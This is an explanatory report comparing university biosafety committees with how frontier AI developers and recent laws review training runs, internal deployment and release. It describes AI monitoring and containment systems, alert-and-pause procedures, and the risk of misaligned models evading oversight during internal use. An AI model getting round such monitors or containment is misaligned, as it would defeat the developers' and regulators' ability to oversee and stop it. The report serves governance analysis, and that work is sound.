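# Institutional biosafety committees as a precedent for internal review of frontier AI training runs

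## What biosafety committees are and how they came about

A research institution sets up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to approve and oversee its own work with genetically altered or hazardous organisms. US universities, hospitals and biotechnology companies have run IBCs since 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, made them a condition of its grants. The committees apply the NIH Guidelines, which NIH first issued that year. About 450 IBCs had registered with NIH by December 2001, according to NIH's conference summary *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*. Just over half were in universities and medical schools, and 27 percent were in industry.

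Companies that build the most capable AI models now have similar internal bodies, which advise on or decide whether to train a model, use it inside the company or release it. These bodies are new, but biosafety committees have half a century of experience, some of it bad, so they are a natural place to look for evidence on how well a committee can judge its own employer's risky work.

### The moratorium, Asilomar and the Guidelines

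Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. The splicing became easy in 1972, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, found that a newly isolated enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA. Any two pieces with these ends will join.

The worry started a little earlier, in 1971, when Berg's group was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The group planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After Mertz described the plan at a workshop, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed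 NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was therefore an interested party as well as a historian.

By the summer of 1973, other researchers had spliced genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Berg's small committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its letter that July. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains did not already have, and on experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The signatories also urged caution with animal DNA in general, asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

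That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. About 150 molecular biologists attended, and Berg had the final say on which of them were invited. A few lawyers also came, as did 16 journalists who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that scientists should not settle the matter without the public, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. On the third evening the lawyers explained legal liability, and one suggested offhand that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including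 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

The Asilomar statement's central idea was that safeguards should match the estimated risk. Some safeguards are physical, and NIH grades them into four biosafety levels (BSL). A BSL-1 laboratory is for organisms that scientists consider harmless, while a BSL-4 laboratory has airlocks, special ventilation and protective suits. Other safeguards are biological, such as using a bacterium too weakened to survive outside the laboratory.

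NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference closed. Fredrickson held a public hearing on the full draft and issued the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976. Unlike regulations, the guidelines did not have the force of law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives two of the reasons for choosing guidelines: scientists would accept them more readily, and NIH could revise them faster as knowledge grew. But the 1976 text had no revision procedure, and Fredrickson conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

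NIH modeled the local committees on institutional review boards, which protect human subjects in medical research, and gave them little power at first. They mainly advised on policy and certified that containment and training were in place. Many scientists opposed even this limited role. Fredrickson wrote that US researchers disliked the idea of local colleagues second-guessing their experiments and preferred decisions from NIH headquarters. But NIH had to approve every change to an ongoing project in advance, and the delays irked researchers. At least partly in response, the revision that took effect in January 1979 handed much of the responsibility back to the institutions and gave IBCs the authority to approve many experiments themselves.

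### Why Congress did not take over

Asilomar was meant to calm the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, it set off scare headlines, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the new genetics. The law-journal article *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes his complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private."

In April 1977 Kennedy introduced a bill that had begun as the Carter administration's proposal, and then rewrote it radically. Fields described the result that August in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. A national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, would set safety standards and license laboratories. Local committees would still review individual projects, but a third of their members would have to be non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian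 Bargain* adds that the commission could send inspectors, revoke licenses and fine violators up to $10,000 a day.

The Senate committee behind the bill argued for the commission because NIH paid for much of the research, which gave its parent department a conflict of interest in regulating it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned of the same conflict. But Harlyn Halvorson, a past president of the American Society for Microbiology, told Fields that the bill would create an expensive bureaucracy and give laypeople too much authority. Halvorson also cited four years of experiments in which inserting foreign DNA into host bacteria had either reduced their capacity to cause disease or left it unchanged.

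Accounts of why the bill failed differ in emphasis. The historian Susan Wright, cited in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), stresses that scientific societies rallied against it. Victor McElheny, who covered Asilomar for the New York Times, says in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) that it died in a House committee partly because the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping the bill couldn't stand each other. The National Library of Medicine describes a Congress split between strict penalties, trust in scientists and deference to local government. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, had by then made the NIH rules a city ordinance.) These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that self-governance continued because Congress couldn't agree on a replacement for the existing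 Guidelines, rather than because Congress chose it.

In the three decades after this choice, no recombinant DNA experiment produced a new epidemic pathogen, and NIH partly credits scientists who followed the Guidelines. Their contribution is hard to establish because the experiments that caused the alarm in 1974 turned out to be much less dangerous than feared, which is why NIH relaxed the rules. Even a weak committee would have had the same clean record on harmless work. *Taking responsibility*, an assessment by the Center for Genetics and Society for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, argues that self-governance protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but bred distrust later.

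The legal basis for the Guidelines has changed little since Fredrickson's time. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) states that compliance is mandatory for every institution that receives NIH funding for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. Because compliance is a condition of funding, NIH can demand changes from an institution that ignores the Guidelines and, at least in theory, withdraw its money. NIH encourages companies it does not fund to comply voluntarily. Separate laws cover work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. NIH has drafted a Biosafety Policy to replace the Guidelines, and the professional association ABSA International (2026) commented on the draft in March.

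### One protocol from start to finish

Under the current Guidelines (NIH, April 2024), an IBC needs at least five members who together have the expertise to assess recombinant DNA work and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must be unaffiliated members, meaning people with no other tie to the institution, who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. A local public health official would qualify. The minimum of two is the same for a committee of twenty as for a committee of five. Kennedy's one-third rule would have required more outsiders on larger committees and barred biologists from those seats.

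Suppose a cell biologist wants to grow a defective virus carrying an added gene in cultured cells, along with a helper virus that supplies what the defective one lacks. As the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and is responsible for it, the biologist first works out where the experiment falls in the Guidelines. This experiment needs the IBC's approval before it starts. Some others are exempt, some need only a notice to the IBC on the day they begin, with review to follow, and a few need NIH's approval as well as the IBC's.

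The investigator registers the project with the committee and proposes a biosafety level. NIH sorts disease-causing agents into four risk groups by hazard, and this kind of work on a virus in the second group can ordinarily go ahead at BSL-2. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the IBC at Virginia Tech, told Undark that the protocols submitted there ran 50 to 100 pages. Adelman went through them with the university's biosafety staff and assigned each to members who knew the field. When nobody on campus did, Adelman looked for a reviewer at another institution.

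The full committee meets to review the virus project, but some work doesn't need a full meeting. UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, for example, let a single reviewer handle minor amendments and BSL-1 work without recombinant DNA, provided the reviewer first confirms that they have the right expertise and no conflict of interest.

Committee members assess the containment level themselves rather than simply accepting the investigator's assessment. They also review the facilities, the procedures, and the training and experience of the staff. If an added gene could promote cancer, the Guidelines call for serious consideration of raising containment by at least one level, for example from BSL-2 to BSL-3. Undark's reporter watched members at New York Medical College argue over whether a virus study belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2. At Columbia University, a community member with a background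 in clinical research asked whether a laboratory had adequate procedures to keep two coronaviruses from mixing.

The members then vote to approve the protocol, reject it or ask the investigator for more information first. A member who works on the project, or has a direct financial interest in it, may answer the committee's questions but can take no other part in the review. If the Guidelines do not cover that type of experiment, the committee cannot authorize it until NIH has set a containment requirement.

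The committee notifies the investigator of the result and keeps minutes. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires institutions to post the minutes online for meetings held since June 1, 2025. The IBC must review ongoing work periodically, though the Guidelines set no standard interval. An investigator who changes the virus or the inserted gene should file a new registration.

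NIH did not charge institutional biosafety committees with judging the science, so they mostly review whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely and largely leave it to others to decide whether anyone should do it.

### Accidents and misuse

*Public Health Preparedness* (GAO, 2023) defines biosafety as the practices and equipment that protect laboratory workers, the community and the environment from hazardous organisms. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.) Biosecurity is the protection of biological materials against theft, loss or misuse. A leaking glove is a biosafety problem, while a researcher stealing a culture to poison someone is a biosecurity problem. The ordinary procedure of an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) deals with biosafety.

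Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. Even if nothing leaks or is stolen, publishing the results could help someone who wants to misuse them. DURC overlaps with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The disputed gain-of-function work makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Both kinds of research became publicly controversial in 2012, when two published experiments showed how to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals.

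The US government responded with reviews separate from the IBC's. Within an institution, an institutional review entity (IRE) reviews dual-use or dangerous gain-of-function research. The IRE sometimes shares members with the IBC or is the same committee under another name. A 2017 framework added a federal review before funding for a narrow class of projects, those that funders could reasonably expect to produce or use a pathogen enhanced to be more dangerous in a pandemic. Federal reviewers weigh a project's benefits against its risks, so they can conclude that an experiment shouldn't happen however good the laboratory is. A researcher might need approval from both an IBC and an IRE for the same experiment, and the two bodies would ask different questions about it.

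### The counterpart in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces or substantially improves such a model. Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which is a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. A typical framework contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help toward making a biological weapon, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. An internal review committee is any body within the company that advises or decides on training, internal deployment or release on grounds of risk, whatever the company calls it.

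An internal committee that reviews AI training runs is comparable to an IBC because each judges work its own institution wants done, whether to win a grant and publish a paper or to produce a model. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has served on its IBC for 20 years, told Undark that leaving review to the institution that will do the work creates a "built-in conflict of interest." His objection also applies to AI companies that review their own training runs.

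The match is far from exact, because an IBC applies rules that an outside agency wrote, whereas an AI company writes its own safety framework. A threshold for help with biological weapons is mainly about misuse, so the AI committee's work is closer to dual-use review than to the ordinary IBC procedure. An AI committee may also have to decide whether to go ahead at all, a question IBCs can mostly avoid.

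GAO has a set of criteria that fits both kinds of committee reasonably well. It drew them up for fields where accidents are unlikely but can have far-reaching effects, and it has applied them to nuclear safety, oil and gas, and high-containment laboratories. Effective oversight, on this account, has five elements:

- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer can actually carry out reviews, and knows the requirements well enough to check compliance with them.
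- Transparency: the people whom the work most affects can get at the key information.
- Technical expertise: the overseer has enough staff with the skill to make sound assessments of safety and security.
- Independence: the overseer is structurally separate from the organizations it oversees.
- Enforcement authority: the overseer has clear and sufficient power to make those organizations comply.

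No internal committee can fully meet the independence criterion, because the institution under review appoints the reviewers. Unaffiliated members and recusal rules partly compensate for this, but how much they help depends heavily on the other four elements. An outsider can do little without the relevant information, the expertise to interpret it and some power to stop the work.

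## How AI developers review training runs and releases

An IBC must approve many recombinant DNA experiments before they begin. No major AI developer has published a rule requiring similar approval before every large training run. OpenAI came closest in September 2026, when it proposed that senior leaders, each with a veto, review a written safety argument before certain kinds of training continue. It has started putting the proposal into practice. At other developers, internal review mostly becomes binding once a model has shown a dangerous ability or is close to release.

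Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, often with software tools, and an automated process rewards the attempts that score well. A model that can run code and reach a network may do damage during RL, long before any customer uses it. A review held only at release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

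### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a model at "Critical" could create new ones. Staff test the model and report on its abilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, testing further or strengthening the safeguards.

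Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's safety reviewers therefore advise executives who are also responsible for releasing the product, whereas an IBC votes on the protocol itself.

It is less clear who now prepares the assessments. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

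At Anthropic, a senior executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company appointed its co-founder Jared Kaplan to the post in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

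A comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, took effect that month. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the risk across its deployed models, along with a roadmap of safety goals. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It has separate provisions for Risk Report procedures, external review and governance.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, gained some powers over this process in April, according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026). It can request an external review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. These powers let the trust scrutinize the company's reasoning but do not include a veto over a training run or a release.

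Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. When a model reaches an earlier alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan, and a corporate governance body reviews and approves it. The February 2025 version listed three possible bodies: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined their names with "and/or", so it did not specify which of them had to approve a plan.

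Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send test results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, and those executives or their delegates make the final decision. Under Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to assign each main risk an owner responsible for reducing it.

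These descriptions leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies and found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Companies may well have firmer internal rules, but outsiders can't hold them to rules they haven't seen.

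### Before a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to build towards, since each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

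The process would look fairly familiar to a member of an IBC. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the steps:

1. The safety case covers how the run will train the model to behave as intended, how its computing environment will contain it, and how monitors will catch bad behavior.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
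3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee has access to the case, and auditors can see enough to check its claims.

This is stricter than an IBC in one respect, because an IBC's majority can outvote a single doubtful member. But the leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for its safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, lists the head of research among both the responsible leaders and the reviewers. IBC members, by contrast, cannot vote on their own protocols.

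Most of the case concerns precautions rather than the model's purpose, so it is closer to ordinary biosafety review than to dual-use review. This also makes it more practical to reach a decision before training. Nobody can know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, but reviewers can check in advance whether the test environment is sealed off from the internet, whether the monitoring works and who will respond to an alarm.

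It is unclear how far the proposal binds OpenAI. The company called its text "initial guidelines" and was still working on a framework to codify them. 卜's article presents the safety case as a requirement for starting or continuing a run, while OpenAI wrote that it "should be required" before continuing one. Both Chinese reports say OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice. The guidelines concern RL, so they do not establish an approval step before pretraining.

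The people who were to do this work have also changed. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases program. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is accurate, a review that depends on written dissent would suffer.

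In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended. The hold followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer can therefore choose to hold a large run before it starts, but OpenAI did so in response to particular circumstances, not because of a standing requirement that every run get approval.

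Anthropic once had a more general commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that this commitment was in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. It could have blocked a training run, although no committee had to approve each run.

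Version 3.0 no longer contained that general promise. In April 2026, about five weeks after that version took effect, Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. A freedom to pause gives an internal reviewer much less leverage than a duty to pause, because a reviewer who wants to stop a run has to persuade the leadership that stopping is wise and can't simply point to a condition that the run fails to meet.

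Anthropic may add a firmer policy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October roadmap calls for a policy on the speed of AI development, separate from its safeguards for individual models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation on the subject and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment with the company.

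The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 contain no general approval step before pretraining either. They rely on testing the model during development and responding to the results.

### During training

Once a model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI first applied this designation on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, after more tests confirmed its suspicion that Astra had crossed the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

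On August 7, before the final designation, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It had earlier concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, and some other training and test runs with tools were not monitored. For two weeks, the company also paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring.

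The new system works partly as a continuous review. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

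The September guidelines would tighten this by suspending a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. They also call for a plan to pause all affected runs when someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. This resembles the rule that an investigator who changes an approved experiment should go back to the IBC, but here a new fact about the safeguards can reopen the decision even if the run hasn't changed. The day after OpenAI published the guidelines, IT之家 reported that the company had paused training of its latest models in response to unexpected behavior by AI agents.

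Less is public about who can stop a run at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some unreleased models and describes monitoring and isolated computing environments for models in training and evaluation. These safeguards alone don't show whether a run has to pass a review at fixed points.

In the same month, the two companies also reached different conclusions about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said the safeguards in its 186-page report, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. This doesn't show that either company was wrong, because their models and safeguards differed and each was applying its own policy.

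Other developers tie a halt to test results. Google DeepMind's response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold may put further development on hold. Microsoft's 2025 framework calls for tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and commits the company to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta's first framework committed it to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. All three commitments are stronger than simply being free to pause, but each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

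### Before internal deployment

A developer's employees often start using a model well before its public release. They may use it to write code, run experiments or help train the next model, and for this work they give it access to systems that no outside customer can reach. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that some kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through external use. If that is right, a developer that reviews only its releases does not review the use more likely to cause this harm.

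In the same report, Anthropic describes a specific review process that it uses before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Before and during internal use, it tests alignment and monitors behavior closely, and for external use it adds protection against misuse.

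It is harder to find out whether a reviewer at either company can refuse permission. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards at the Critical threshold applies here because it covers all development. Below that threshold, its main published rule is about release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

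Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some internal uses in September 2025. It now reviews a safety case before any large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached a critical capability level for AI research, meaning the model could greatly speed up AI development. Because the requirement is limited to large-scale deployments, smaller internal uses could go ahead without that review.

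In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that the external checks developers commission largely did not cover the risks of using models internally before release. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which could narrow this gap at the company.

### Before release

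Internal review has the most force at release. OpenAI's own policy bars it from deploying a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risk, although its Safety Advisory Group only advises on whether the model has met this requirement. At Google DeepMind, the appropriate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the external release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. xAI's August 2025 framework instead included a numerical release criterion, under which the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

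Anthropic's Risk Reports cover several models at once, so the policy also provides for updates between reports when an individual model changes the risk assessment. The company can go further than the policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause, which Amodei announced in an essay, did not in itself stop training or internal use.

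The table compares the three developers with the most detailed public procedures. "Binding" means that the company has committed to meeting a condition before it proceeds, whether or not an outside body can enforce that condition.

| Decision point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Safety case and vetoes proposed for frontier RL, now being introduced; no general approval step for pretraining | No general approval step; pause at the company's discretion | No general approval step |
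| During training | Binding safeguards at Critical; staff expected to pause after an unresolved top-priority alert | Monitoring and containment; pause at the company's discretion | Approved response plan at an alert threshold; a hold is possible |
| Before internal deployment | Alignment tests and monitoring; binding safeguards at Critical | Dedicated review process; public commitment to a veto unclear | Safety case for some large-scale uses |
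| Before release | Binding safeguards at High; advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Risk assessment, with updates for individual models; company decides | Binding safety case at a critical capability level |

Even the binding entries depend on a policy that the company can revise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first announce the change and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. An IBC can't lower its containment requirements because a rival university has done so.

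### What the law requires

California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary policies into legal duties on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

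A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover internal governance and the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

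SB 53 requires some form of internal review before release and before extensive internal use, but leaves its design to the company. The law doesn't prescribe a committee, give a safety officer a veto or require approval before training. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a breach of the company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as such a breach. Companies have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to breach.

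New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's approach more closely. The amended act also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. It requires them to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

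The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, so New York, like California, mainly enforces the process that a company has described for itself.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends, but the provider doesn't have to wait for permission.

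Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Signatories commit to assessing a model at suitable points throughout its life, which they may define by training computation or stage of development. They also commit to proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. Of the rules described here, this second commitment comes closest to a legal counterpart of IBC approval, because it can apply during training. But the signatory decides what is acceptable, and the code does not require a separate committee to approve the start of each run.

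The code is more specific about responsibility inside the company. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign and document responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risk. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the checking. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to meet the Californian and European rules. It serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code calls for. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law.

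OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it. The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is debatable how early in a model's development the Commission can use these powers, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

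## Deciding which work must be reviewed

Biosafety committees can review only the work they know about, and some chairs have long suspected that researchers don't tell them about all of it. For *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), GAO surveyed the chairs of all 312 committees then registered with NIH, and 261 replied. Among chairs at public institutions, 35 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that researchers there were, without the committee's knowledge, doing recombinant DNA work that needed its approval. Among chairs at companies, 26 percent thought so.

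Some of the other chairs may have been too confident. GAO knew from an earlier inquiry of 25 universities where researchers in 1984 were at least considering releasing genetically engineered organisms within five years. At 16 of the 25, the chair said in 1987 that the committee had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers had probably dropped their plans, but it seems unlikely that all had.

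### Agents, effects and forecasts

Biosafety rules use three main kinds of trigger to require committee review. An agent list names organisms and toxins, and a researcher who uses one of them must submit the project. An effect list names outcomes, such as making a virus resistant to a drug. A forecasting rule requires the researcher to predict how dangerous the result could be and to submit the project if the predicted danger is high enough.

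Agent lists are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check which agents a lab has. But they go out of date, and they don't distinguish between growing a listed virus and making it more dangerous. Effect lists do make that distinction, though applying them takes some judgment, since biologists can disagree about whether a planned change enhances anything. Forecasting rules can in principle catch an experiment that nobody thought to list. However, they rely on a prediction by the person who wants to do the experiment, and who will have to wait if that prediction triggers a review.

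The NIH Guidelines set the level of review by the agent involved, the effect of the experiment and, in some cases, a simple quantity. The strictest tiers cover a few specific effects. A researcher who wants to give a microbe resistance to a drug needs approval from both the NIH director and the IBC if the microbe doesn't naturally acquire that resistance and the change could make a disease harder to control. Cloning the gene for a toxin that kills at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight needs approval from NIH staff and the IBC. A much larger tier, which includes most experiments with microbes in the higher risk groups and cultures of more than 10 liters, needs only the IBC's approval before work starts. For work in cultured cells with no more than two-thirds of a virus's genome, the researcher usually only has to notify the committee. Much routine work with standard laboratory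 strains of *E. coli* and yeast is exempt.

The 10-liter and two-thirds thresholds are useful because a researcher can check them before starting work. They don't measure danger directly, but they roughly track how much could spill and whether the virus could reproduce.

The exemptions have grown a lot since 1976. GAO reported that by 1987, roughly 15 percent of the work covered by the original Guidelines still needed approval. Expanding the exemptions was a sensible response to a decade of experience, and it left committees more time for the remaining work. But a committee may have no record of an exempt project, so it may never find out if a researcher wrongly classifies an experiment as exempt.

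Dual-use research got its own triggers much later. The first government-wide policy on DURC, issued in March 2012, told federal agencies to look through the research they were funding. A second policy, in 2014, gave much of the job to the institutions. Both combined an agent list with an effect list. The 15 agents included the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu. The seven effects were:

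- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated

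Under the 2014 policy, the principal investigator first checked whether a project used one of the 15 agents. If it did, the institutional review entity (IRE) decided whether researchers could reasonably anticipate any of the seven effects, and then whether the project met the full definition of DURC. A project had to match both lists, so making an unlisted virus more transmissible fell outside the policy, however dangerous the result might be. In 2024 the government replaced the two policies with a single one that had a longer agent list and nine effects. In 2026 it replaced that policy with one that added a signed attestation.

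### The elm trees at Montana State

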